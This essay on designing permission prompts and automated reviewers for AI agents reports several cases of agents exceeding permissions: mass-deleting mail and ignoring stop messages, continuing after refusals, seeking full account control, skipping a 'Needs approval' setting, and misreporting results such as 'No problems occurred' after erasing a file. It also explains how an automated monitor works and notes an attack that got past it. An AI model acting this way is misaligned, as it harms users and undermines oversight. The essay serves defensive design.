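Habituation is the weakening of a response as the same thing keeps happening. It is one of the main causes of approval fatigue, and it sets in fast. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional MRI to track people's brain activity as they viewed security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second time someone saw a warning, and fell further after that.

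Some of the same researchers followed this up over a longer period in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). They scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. A person's gaze paused on an image about nine times on the first day and about seven times by the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

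Looking less at a warning doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, so the researchers also ran a field experiment with 102 students. Every weekday for three weeks, each student downloaded and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and made them pass a quiz on the four before starting. At first the students turned down 87% of the apps that asked for one. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same turned down only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance turned down 76%.

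The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the four risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, and about the safe ones at 2. They also weren't overloaded, as they saw fewer than five prompts a day. Their task was easier in some ways than supervising an agent. More than a third of the warnings they saw contained a risky permission, and they knew what to look for, whereas someone supervising an agent may go for weeks without seeing a request they should refuse.

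Varying the look of a prompt therefore helps, though attention still declines. Another approach is to draw the eye to the detail that matters. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments on design features it calls attractors. Some attractors only changed how a dialog looked, while others briefly held back the risky option so that people would look at the important information first. People seem to need such help. Vance and colleagues mention an experiment in which people clicked quickly through identical dialogs, and only 14% noticed straight away when the message changed.

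### Asking until someone says yes

Attackers can also repeat prompts deliberately. Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes an attacker who had probably bought a contractor's password and repeatedly tried to log in to the contractor's account. Each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login. These requests kept the attacker out until the contractor accepted one. The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts and internal tools, including Slack.

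The contractor's record on individual prompts was excellent, but an attacker needs only one approval, and even a small chance of error adds up over many requests. If someone refuses each bad request 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that they refuse twenty in a row is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The attacker therefore has about a 64% chance of getting at least one approval.

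An agent that keeps retrying a refused action puts the user in much the same position, even if nobody is attacking. The software should apply a refusal to any repeat of the same request and stop asking after a few attempts. When a company tests its prompts, it should count how often a whole series of requests ends in an approval, as well as counting single prompts.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

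In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test so far of permission prompts for AI agents. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, which contained none of their own code or projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text was different, so nothing dangerous could run if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its model that checks commands in place of a person, and it blocked 937, or 89%.

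The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. It follows that the reviewer and the testers both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. Adding these testers as a second check behind the reviewer would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. People in that role might catch more, though, because someone who sees only a few requests might look at them more carefully than these testers did.

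The testers' catch rate also fell, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different stages and don't show that any individual got worse. The drop does, however, fit the research on habituation.

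The rate at which programmers catch dangerous commands in their own work may not be 13.6%. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and earlier studies suggest that this makes people careless. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment with a bank website in which 53% of all participants clicked past a security warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another study they review, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. The test may also have overstated the rate, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were obviously dangerous, which real ones often aren't. Even if people on their own machines caught twice as many dangerous commands, they would still approve nearly three quarters of them.

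Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in the article announcing auto mode as the default for most individual and team subscribers. In the same article, it reported that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

The 89% doesn't show how often the reviewer wrongly blocks ordinary actions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its own staff. Auto mode also missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, which are harder to spot than an obviously destructive command. Both figures are for an earlier version of the reviewer.

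Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. It examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had something to lose, but they had chosen their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model graded the sessions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the experiment, auto mode did better than people answering prompts as they usually do, but nobody was trying to review each command carefully.

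### How to test a permission system

The surest way for a company to find out whether people read its product's prompts is to insert seeded requests, which are prompts for actions that a careful person would refuse and that the software cannot carry out. On the Barcelona trip, the assistant might ask to pay a hotel $2,400 when the traveller has just chosen one for $1,400, or to email the itinerary to an address that nobody has mentioned.

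Each seeded request needs a legitimate counterpart of the same length and layout, such as the $1,400 payment to the right hotel. Two people who know the task but didn't write the requests should decide separately which ones a user ought to refuse. The company should drop any they disagree on, because otherwise it may be measuring differences of opinion.

The seeded request must also be one that a reader can catch. Nobody reading only the prompt could have caught the earlier request to send report.csv, so approvals of a request like that don't show whether people are paying attention. A few such requests are worth including to find out what the prompts fail to show, but their results should be counted separately.

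Seeded requests should appear at random points in a session, and the software should record how many prompts came before each one so the company can compare early and late answers. They should also be rare, because if one prompt in ten is suspicious, people learn to look for them and the results will make the product look better than it is. Anthropic used one per session, which is more realistic but requires many participants.

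*Both approval rates are worth reporting.* Suppose a new design cuts the unsafe approval rate from 60% to 20%, and the legitimate approval rate falls from 98% to 70%. In 1,000 requests of which 2 are dangerous, the new design stops on average 0.8 more dangerous actions and blocks about 280 more harmless ones. That could be a good trade-off for bank transfers, but it would be a very bad one for calendar entries, and users would soon look for a way to turn the prompts off.

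After some of the decisions, testers should ask people what the action would have done and who or what it would have affected. Felt and colleagues' survey is a good model. Most of their questions included one plainly wrong answer and another that tested a fine distinction, such as whether permission to read a calendar also allows an app to add events to it. People could also choose "none of these" or "I don't know", and an answer counted as correct only if they picked all the right options and no wrong ones.

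A question shown while the prompt is still on the screen tests whether people could have understood the prompt, which is what consent requires, whereas one shown after the prompt has gone tests whether they took it in. The questions should follow ordinary prompts as well as seeded ones, because otherwise they reveal which prompts were seeded. Even then they will make people more attentive, so it is best to ask them at the end of a session or give them to a separate group.

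*Timing the decisions.* Adults read roughly four words a second, so someone who approves a 40-word prompt after one second hasn't read it all. Akhawe and Felt found that 47% of the people who clicked past Chrome's SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. Clicks were also fastest for the most common type of SSL error. Time is only a rough guide, because a long pause may mean that the user stepped away, and a quick "yes" to a familiar request can be sensible. Comparing the times for each seeded request and its twin is more useful. If people take no longer over the wrong hotel than the right one, they probably haven't noticed the difference.

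A few days after people approve actions, the company can show them some of the real ones and what each one did, and ask whether they would approve them again. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to plant in a test. The question has to separate regret about giving permission from regret about the outcome, since a traveller who dislikes a noisy hotel may have known exactly what they were paying for. A lack of regret, like a lack of complaints, is weak evidence that a prompt was fair.

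Together these measures help show what is going wrong. If people can explain a prompt while looking at it but approve the seeded requests anyway, they have probably stopped reading, and the first remedy is to show fewer prompts. If they can't explain a prompt even while looking at it, the wording needs to be improved. If they understand the prompts and catch the seeded requests but often regret what they approved, the test probably leaves out the kinds of request that cause trouble in practice.

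### How many seeded requests are enough

A confidence interval shows how far off a sample's result might be through chance alone. For a share p out of n independent answers, the usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so p is 0.136. The square root is 0.0106 and the margin is about 0.021, which gives an interval from 11.5% to 15.6%. The unsafe approval rate was therefore 86.4%, with an interval from 84.4% to 88.5%. These intervals don't account for the artificial setting, which could easily shift the result by more than two points.

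Few companies will test a thousand people. Suppose one sends a single seeded request to each of 30 people and all 30 refuse. The formula doesn't work here, because with no approvals it gives a margin of zero, which would mean the company could be certain. Instead, the company can find the highest true unsafe approval rate at which 30 refusals would still have at least a 5% chance of happening. If the true rate is r, the chance of 30 refusals is (1 − r)^30. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), which is about 0.095.

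If all 30 people refuse, a company can therefore conclude only that users approve fewer than about 9.5% of such requests, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of refusals gives a quick estimate of this limit, here 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the company would need 299 refusals and no approvals.

These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Thirty answers from one person are much weaker evidence than one answer each from thirty people, because that person may be unusually careful. Comparing groups also requires larger samples. If 17 of 100 people caught a seeded request early in a session, and 5 of another 100 caught one late, the intervals would be about 10% to 24% for the early group and about 1% to 9% for the late group. These barely avoid overlapping, so a much smaller study could easily fail to detect a decline as steep as the one Anthropic found.

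### The ethics of seeding

A seeded request misleads the person who sees it, and researchers have handled this in different ways. Felt and colleagues introduced themselves as computer science students and didn't say they worked on security until the end. The students in Vance and colleagues' field experiment believed the app store had nothing to do with the researchers, a deception the university's ethics board had approved. Akhawe and Felt didn't need to deceive anyone, because they only counted people's responses to real warnings.

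A company that tests its own users or staff should first get their agreement to occasional test prompts, without saying when these will appear. Knowing about the tests will make some people more alert, so the results will overstate a little how carefully they normally read, but the alternative is to deceive people who never agreed to take part. This agreement has limits, much like consent to an unspecified surprise in Dougherty's example. It would cover a request to pay the wrong hotel, but not a fake message that the traveller's savings were on their way to a stranger. Someone outside the product team should review the test prompts before they are used.

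The company should tell people about the seeded requests soon afterwards, ideally at the end of the session, so that nobody who approved one has to look for damage. The security team needs to know about the test too, because the most careful users may report the request. At work, managers should see results for groups and never for individuals. Employees who fear a bad mark are safest refusing everything, which ruins the measurement. It would also be unfair to punish them for fatigue that the product probably caused.

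Testing during real work requires two more precautions. First, the seeded request should be an extra prompt, with the genuine request following separately. Anthropic could replace the text of a genuine prompt because its testers were in an artificial environment. On a live account, the person would be answering a question about one action while a different one was pending, and nobody would have approved the real action. Second, if someone answers a seeded request with "always allow", the software must discard that choice so that the test doesn't leave a standing rule in place.

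## Which actions should reach a person

People stop reading permission prompts when they see too many, so a permission system should save prompts for requests that need a person's decision. Most tool calls don't, such as searching for flights or correcting a spelling in a document that keeps its old versions. The designer has to decide in advance which calls the software makes impossible, which it allows at once, which it sends to an automated reviewer such as Claude Code's auto mode, and which it puts to a person.

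### A sorting procedure

Reversibility matters most, because a mistake that someone can easily undo rarely justifies an interruption. Deleting a wrong calendar entry takes a second, but nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it. Quantity also matters. Moving one message to the bin is easy to undo, but moving several thousand is in effect a different action, even if the agent uses the same tool.

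Whether an action should reach a person also depends on who else it affects. Users can accept risks to their own files, but they can't accept them for a colleague whose work is in the same folder.

The sensitivity of the data matters even when the agent only reads it. The files an agent reads usually go to the company that runs the model, as Anthropic points out in its Claude Code documentation, and a later tool call could send their contents elsewhere.

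Whether an action fits the task is the hardest property to check with a fixed rule, because it depends on what the user asked for. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project. The agent had permission to edit every file it touched, but it also changed other projects that nobody had asked it to change.

The name of the tool settles none of this. In an example from Anthropic, uploading code to a team's private store is routine, while uploading the same code to a public one is a leak. The software therefore has to look at the details of each call, and it can apply four steps in order:

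1. Make an action impossible if the agent's job never requires it and it could do serious harm. A travel assistant has no reason to open saved passwords, empty the mail bin for good or change its own permission settings. The designer should leave out the tool or withhold the access, so that there is nothing to approve.
2. Put a call to a person if nobody could fully undo it and a mistake would matter. This covers most payments, messages to people outside the organisation, deletions without a backup and any disclosure of sensitive data.
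3. Allow a call if someone can easily undo it, it affects only the user, it involves no sensitive data, and a simple rule can establish that it belongs to the task. The software should still log it.
4. Send everything else to an automated reviewer, which compares the call with what the user asked for. The reviewer can allow the call, block it or refer it to the person.

If the software can't determine one of these properties, it should assume the worse answer. A downloaded script with unknown effects can't pass the third step, even if the command that starts it is short.

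The second step needs an exception for small actions that the user has already spelled out. Someone who types "email Ana that I'll be ten minutes late" has authorised that message, and a prompt would only ask them to approve it again. The exception should apply only when the recipient and content match what the user typed, and large payments should still get a prompt, since people mistype amounts.

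### What practitioners want to be asked about

People who work with agents seem to sort requests in much the same way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits. 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 67.3% were less willing to grant a request that didn't match the task.

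Many also had absolute limits: 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information, and 56.1% said they would never grant full administrator rights. These answers support blocking some actions outright instead of asking for approval. A person who would always refuse a request gains nothing from seeing it, and might approve it by mistake when tired.

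They also show that no single way of sorting actions will suit everybody. More than half of these practitioners would rule out letting an assistant search a user's mail for a booking reference, but plenty of travellers would allow it. The designer can choose sensible defaults, but users need to be able to move an action to a stricter category.

The survey is weaker evidence of what people do. In it, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, but studies of older prompts suggest that people overstate this. The respondents were also volunteers who work in software, many of them recruited through online forums or professional contacts, so their limits may not be typical of other users. One interviewee who sometimes bypassed permissions altogether complained that prompts kept them from working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

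Many practitioners supervise agents in other ways. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, 52.3% check the result afterwards, and 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more. For reversible actions, a readable log and a working undo button can replace a prompt, but they are much less useful after a payment.

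### A day of 200 tool calls

Suppose the office manager of a small design firm has an agent organise a client workshop in Barcelona, and the agent attempts 200 tool calls over a day. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the sorting works.

| What the agent tries to do | Calls | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web and read the workshop's files, calendar and mail folder | 112 | Allowed |
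| Edit documents in the project folder, which keeps old versions | 38 | Allowed |
| Write email drafts and add entries to the manager's own calendar | 16 | Allowed |
| Run scripts, download files, open other folders, share files with colleagues | 23 | Automated reviewer |
| Email clients and suppliers | 5 | Person |
| Pay deposits for the venue and hotel | 2 | Person |
| Send the guests' passport details to the hotel | 1 | Person |
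| Open saved passwords or permanently delete mail | 3 | Impossible |

Suppose the reviewer allows 20 of its 23 calls, blocks 2, and refers a request to open a folder of staff contracts to the manager. The manager then sees 9 prompts, for 5 emails, 2 payments, the passport details and the contracts folder. If the software had asked about everything except searching and reading, the manager would have seen 88.

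Grouping can reduce the number further. If four of the five emails are the same invitation, one prompt can show the text with all four recipients, which leaves 6 prompts. At ten seconds each, 88 prompts would take almost 15 minutes, and the manager would probably stop reading long before the end. At half a minute each, 6 prompts would take three minutes.

The reviewer will sometimes block a harmless call. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured for auto mode, this would happen to the manager's agent less than once a day, and the agent could usually find another way to do the same thing.

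The saving depends on putting the right calls in the "allowed" group, because nobody reviews those 166 calls before they run. If the project folder didn't keep old versions, the 38 edits would not be easy to undo. In that case, turning on version history would be better than showing 38 more prompts. Designers can often change an action so that it no longer needs approval, for example by delaying outgoing mail for a minute or moving deleted files to a bin.

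### Why the software has to enforce the rule

Telling an agent in plain words to ask before acting isn't a reliable safeguard. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as director of superintelligence alignment and safety research at Meta, discovered this in February 2026.

Yue asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text a model can handle at once. The shortened version no longer contained the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting mail in bulk. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reproduced Yue's account on his blog.

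A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept running commands. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

The instruction to wait was text in the model's input, so it could work only while the text was there and the model followed it. A rule in the software that runs the tool calls depends on neither condition, because that software checks every call before running it. The messages telling the agent to stop were also text for the model to act on, so they had the same weakness. A stop button should cut off the agent's access to its tools directly.

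Yue's earlier test couldn't have revealed this fault, which appeared only when the inbox was large enough. But the task didn't need a permission prompt, because Yue wanted suggestions, and an agent can make those with read-only access to the mail.

The software also has to enforce refusals. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. If a person refuses to let an agent delete anything in a folder, the software should stop the agent from doing so with any tool, including tools it hasn't tried yet.

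### Sandboxing removes the need to ask

A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which a program can use only the files and connections someone has chosen for it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code's sandbox limits which folders the agent can change and which internet addresses it can contact. The agent works freely within both limits, and a prompt appears only if it tries to go beyond them.

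The operating system enforces these limits, and they also apply to any script or program that the agent starts. This solves part of the problem with prompts for setup scripts. The user may still not know what a script does, but the sandbox limits which files it can change and which addresses it can contact. Both limits are necessary because an agent that can contact any address can leak the files it reads, and one that can change any file may be able to remove the limit on its connections.

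Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The same cut would take the office manager's 88 prompts down to 14, though the actual reduction would depend on how much of the work stayed inside the sandbox. Anthropic gives no matching figure for harm.

Sandboxing also helps people who couldn't judge the prompts. Users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, may not know how to read a command that finds and deletes temporary files. Asking them to approve one would fail the test of whether they could have understood the request. Claude Cowork instead runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has chosen. The software can make a folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletions.

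A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it from bad edits, and an agent with any internet access can still leak what it reads. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs. Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, such as a hotel-booking service, run outside the sandbox. A list of approved sites can let an agent use everything those sites offer, so the list should also restrict what the agent can do on each one.

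The larger limitation is that many useful actions are meant to have effects outside the sandbox. A workshop invitation has to reach the clients and a deposit has to reach the hotel, and restricting an agent to one folder can't ensure that the deposit amount is right. Actions like these need either a reviewer or a person.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode resembles the sorting procedure, except that a model makes most of the decisions that would otherwise go to a person. According to Anthropic, tools that can only read or search run without review, as do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Edits to files in the current project also skip review, because programmers usually keep a history of those files and can inspect or reverse the changes. Everything else goes to the model for review, including commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the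 computer. Auto mode suspends any rule that lets the agent run any code, because most actions could then bypass review.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first stage blocks an action, the second reviews the same information and reasons through the decision at length. In Anthropic's test on ordinary actions, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, equivalent to 17 of the office manager's 200 calls. The second stage reduced this to the 0.4% mentioned earlier, but in a separate test it also let through a few more of the dangerous actions.

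The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations and the text that tools return, so that neither the agent nor a stranger writing on a web page can argue for approval. Anthropic also tried a reviewer that saw only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested, which shows that a reviewer needs the user's own words to judge whether a call fits the task.

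The reviewer follows more than twenty standard rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, or bypass other people's checks. It then checks whether the user authorised the particular action, and Anthropic deliberately made this check strict. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on a program) doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "Can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. In a case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to set up a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked it because the access was far broader than the request.

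When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. If it is running without a screen, it ends the session. The reviewer is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. Users who want to do one of these things have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

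### How well auto mode works

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It also did better in the flagged sessions from real projects, where serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of sessions with manual approval. A model scored the harm from 0, for a fully reversible change to the user's own working files, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, and a score of 7 or more counted as serious. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

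These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then be slightly more common in auto mode, affecting about 7 sessions per 1,000 compared with about 6 in manual mode. Nothing suggests that the flagging was this uneven, but the published percentages can't rule it out.

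Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. The company wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as financial fraud, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. By the method in the previous section, the true success rate is below about 4% if only the 72 scenarios count. The limit would be about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but ten runs of the same scenario aren't.

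The test is also weak evidence of how much auto mode contributed, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence about automated review. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when its automated reviewer was on, a fall of about 70%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

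Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. In March 2026, he had objected to AI-based protections because they are "non-deterministic by nature". A non-deterministic safeguard may give different answers to the same request, so a long run of successes doesn't guarantee the next one. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that could get past auto mode.

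People are not deterministic either, and the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An automated reviewer that usually catches an agent's ordinary mistakes is a clear improvement. The objection is stronger against an attacker, who can keep trying and then reuse a successful attack on everyone with the same reviewer. Willison would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which amounts to making more actions impossible. An automated reviewer is best used on the remaining calls, and the most serious of those should still go to a person.

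### Predicting what the user would say

Auto mode reduces prompts by judging whether an action is safe and authorised. A system could also reduce them by predicting how a particular user would answer. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States and had them train an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data that a tool requested, participants chose whether to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it.

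The researchers then gave a language model some of each person's decisions, together with details such as their age and attitude to privacy. They added predictions based on what people with similar histories had chosen. The model predicted 85.1% of the person's other decisions correctly.

Saying yes to every request would have been right 69% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions were to share. The model wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. When Wu and colleagues kept only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered about a quarter of the requests. The model did worse for people whose choices varied between areas of life, and for one of them it was right only 49% of the time.

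The test included only the "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again. A prediction is least able to replace a person in those cases.

A model that perfectly predicted people's decisions would also reproduce their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed a task required some piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. If people had given some of the earlier approvals out of fatigue, the model would learn from those too.

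Even if an assistant correctly predicts that a user would approve a request, it doesn't yet have their permission. A neighbour who rightly expects that someone would lend them a car still has to ask. Predictions are safer for turning requests down, since a wrongly predicted refusal causes the user some inconvenience, and the software can let them reverse it. An assistant could reasonably rely on a predicted "yes" to share someone's taste in films with a streaming service, but not to send their passport to a hotel.

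### When users don't know that a model is deciding

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. Many aimed to save the user work, to define rules with mathematical precision, or to enforce rules with ordinary code that always gives the same answer. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission after setting it.

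Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These tended either to ask for permission constantly or to leave the decision to a model that users had little control over. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail there without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed approval to open Gmail.

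In the most troubling case, the Claude chatbot sometimes let a model decide whether to ask for approval, without telling the user, even when the "Needs approval" setting was selected. In one test, it created an email draft without showing a prompt, and the technical log marked the call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could prevent it only by disabling the tool entirely. Codex had a visible setting for automated review, which was off by default.

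Creating a draft is harmless, and the sorting procedure would allow it without a prompt, but the "Needs approval" setting was untrue. Someone who chooses that setting expects to make the decision, and may connect a more sensitive account as a result. Michael and Roesner argue that a permission system must be open about when and how it uses a model to decide. The setting should at least have been labelled "Claude decides when to ask".

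### Is delegating approval a form of consent?

A user can authorise a model to review an agent's calls, much as the patient in Faden and Beauchamp's account could leave every treatment decision to a doctor. This counts as consent only if the user knows that a model will be deciding, knows roughly what kinds of action it can allow, and has a real option to keep making the decisions themselves. The undisclosed review in the Claude chatbot meets none of these conditions, though a programmer who reads about auto mode and switches it on probably does consent.

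Default settings are harder to judge. On the individual and team plans where auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, users who hadn't chosen another setting see a notice and can switch back with a keyboard shortcut. By the reasoning in Planet49, leaving a default unchanged doesn't show agreement. Miller and Wertheimer's fair-transaction view more readily allows it to count as consent, because the notice is clear and refusing is easy. A clear notice and an easy way to refuse seem good enough for actions that someone can undo, but the software should ask the user to choose before a model takes over decisions about payments or private data.

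This matters more as auto mode spreads beyond programming. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans. The published safety results cover only Claude Code, and people who use the other apps for mail or office work may have a much vaguer idea of what they are delegating.

Even when a user validly delegates approval to a reviewer, the user hasn't consented to everything the reviewer allows. Suppose a couple going on holiday ask a house-sitter to decide which repair workers to let in. If the sitter lets in a plumber the couple have never met, the plumber has the couple's permission, because choosing was the sitter's job. But if the sitter is fooled by a burglar posing as a repair worker, the couple haven't consented to the burglary, even though they accepted some risk that the sitter would make a mistake.

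In the same way, a user who delegates the arrangements for a workshop has consented to an ordinary room booking that the reviewer allows, even without seeing it. That consent doesn't cover sending the client list to a stranger, even if the reviewer allows it. A hotel that receives a normal booking can rely on it even though the reviewer might have been wrong, for the same reason that it could rely on the tired traveller's hasty "yes". The company that supplies both the agent and the reviewer has a weaker claim to rely on the approval, because it knows much more than the hotel about how the decision was made.

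The log should keep these cases apart. If a model allowed a call, the entry should say so and record when the user delegated the decision and what the delegation covered. In that case, "approved by user" would be false and would mislead anyone who later checked the log to see what the user had agreed to.

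## What the prompt should show

The office manager in the workshop example still has six prompts to answer and needs to be able to judge each request from what is on the screen. For that to be possible, the software that will run the action, rather than the agent, has to describe it, and the approval has to cover only what the prompt showed.

### The software should describe the action

Agents can misreport their own actions, even when nobody has tampered with them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing files, most of them from GitHub. In 68% of the reports of harm that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account, for instance by making up test results. One agent stated "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. People tend to publish the worst cases, so these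 figures don't measure how often agents go wrong.

An agent can be wrong about what a command will do, and after a prompt injection, an attacker may have influenced the wording of its permission prompt. The software has the tool call itself, so ordinary code can fill in a fixed sentence with details from the call, such as the hotel, dates and price of a booking. The agent's reasons for the request can still be useful, but they belong in a separate part of the prompt.

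The details of a call can be hard to read. A call might identify the hotel by an account number and give the price in cents, so the software has to look up the hotel's name and convert the price before it shows the prompt. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, saves the results of such lookups with the rest of the call. Lookups can go wrong too, but a programmer can test them in advance, unlike a sentence the agent makes up on the spot.

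The agent writes some of the text in a call, such as the subject line of an email or the name of a new file. If the software shows that file name in the prompt, it repeats the agent's description of the file. The software should label such text as the agent's and add details it has checked, such as the file's column headings and number of rows.

### An approval should cover only what was on the screen

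Hossain and colleagues cite research that found the action a person approves can differ from the action that runs. An approval that carries over to a different action fails the coverage question in the test for consent, because someone who agreed to pay a hotel $1,400 hasn't agreed to pay it $1,600. The log also becomes useless as evidence, since nobody can tell later which action the person meant to approve.

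Software can save the complete call before asking for approval, so the agent can't rewrite it afterward. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the system stores the tool's name and all the inputs, shows them to the person, and runs the stored copy if the person approves. The agent can work on other things while it waits, and it receives the person's reason if they refuse.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, uses single-use permits instead. Each approval creates a permit for one operation with particular inputs. When the agent makes a protected call, the software looks for an unused permit that matches it exactly and rejects the call if there isn't one. It marks the permit as used just before the tool runs, so one approval can't authorize two hotel bookings. A permit doesn't override other rules, and it stays unused if one of them blocks the call. *Agenra* includes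 a proof that every protected call has passed the other rules and used up a matching permit before it runs. The proof applies only to calls that go through this software, so a designer has to route every call to a sensitive tool through it.

An exact match is of little use if what the inputs refer to can change. Somebody may edit a file without renaming it, so the approval has to apply to the version that the prompt described. *Agenra* therefore gives each piece of data a permanent reference, and requires a new approval even when identical content arrives under a new reference.

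Strict matching produces more prompts. If the hotel's price rises from $1,400 to $1,412 while the traveller is reading, the software has to prompt again, and too many such prompts would bring back approval fatigue. A better solution is to put the leeway in the prompt. "Pay this hotel up to $1,450" lets the software accept the new price, and the traveller has still approved exactly what was on the screen. If the price goes above the limit, the new prompt should highlight what has changed, so that the traveller doesn't have to compare the two prompts.

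### The precedent in European payment rules

Banks in the European Union already have to meet both requirements for many online payments, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). The regulation sets out how banks must carry out strong customer authentication, in which customers prove who they are in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. This produces a code that authorises the payment. Article 5 adds a rule called dynamic linking, which has four parts:

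- The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and that payee.
- The bank may accept the code only if it matches the amount and payee to which the payer agreed.
- Any change to either of them makes the code invalid.

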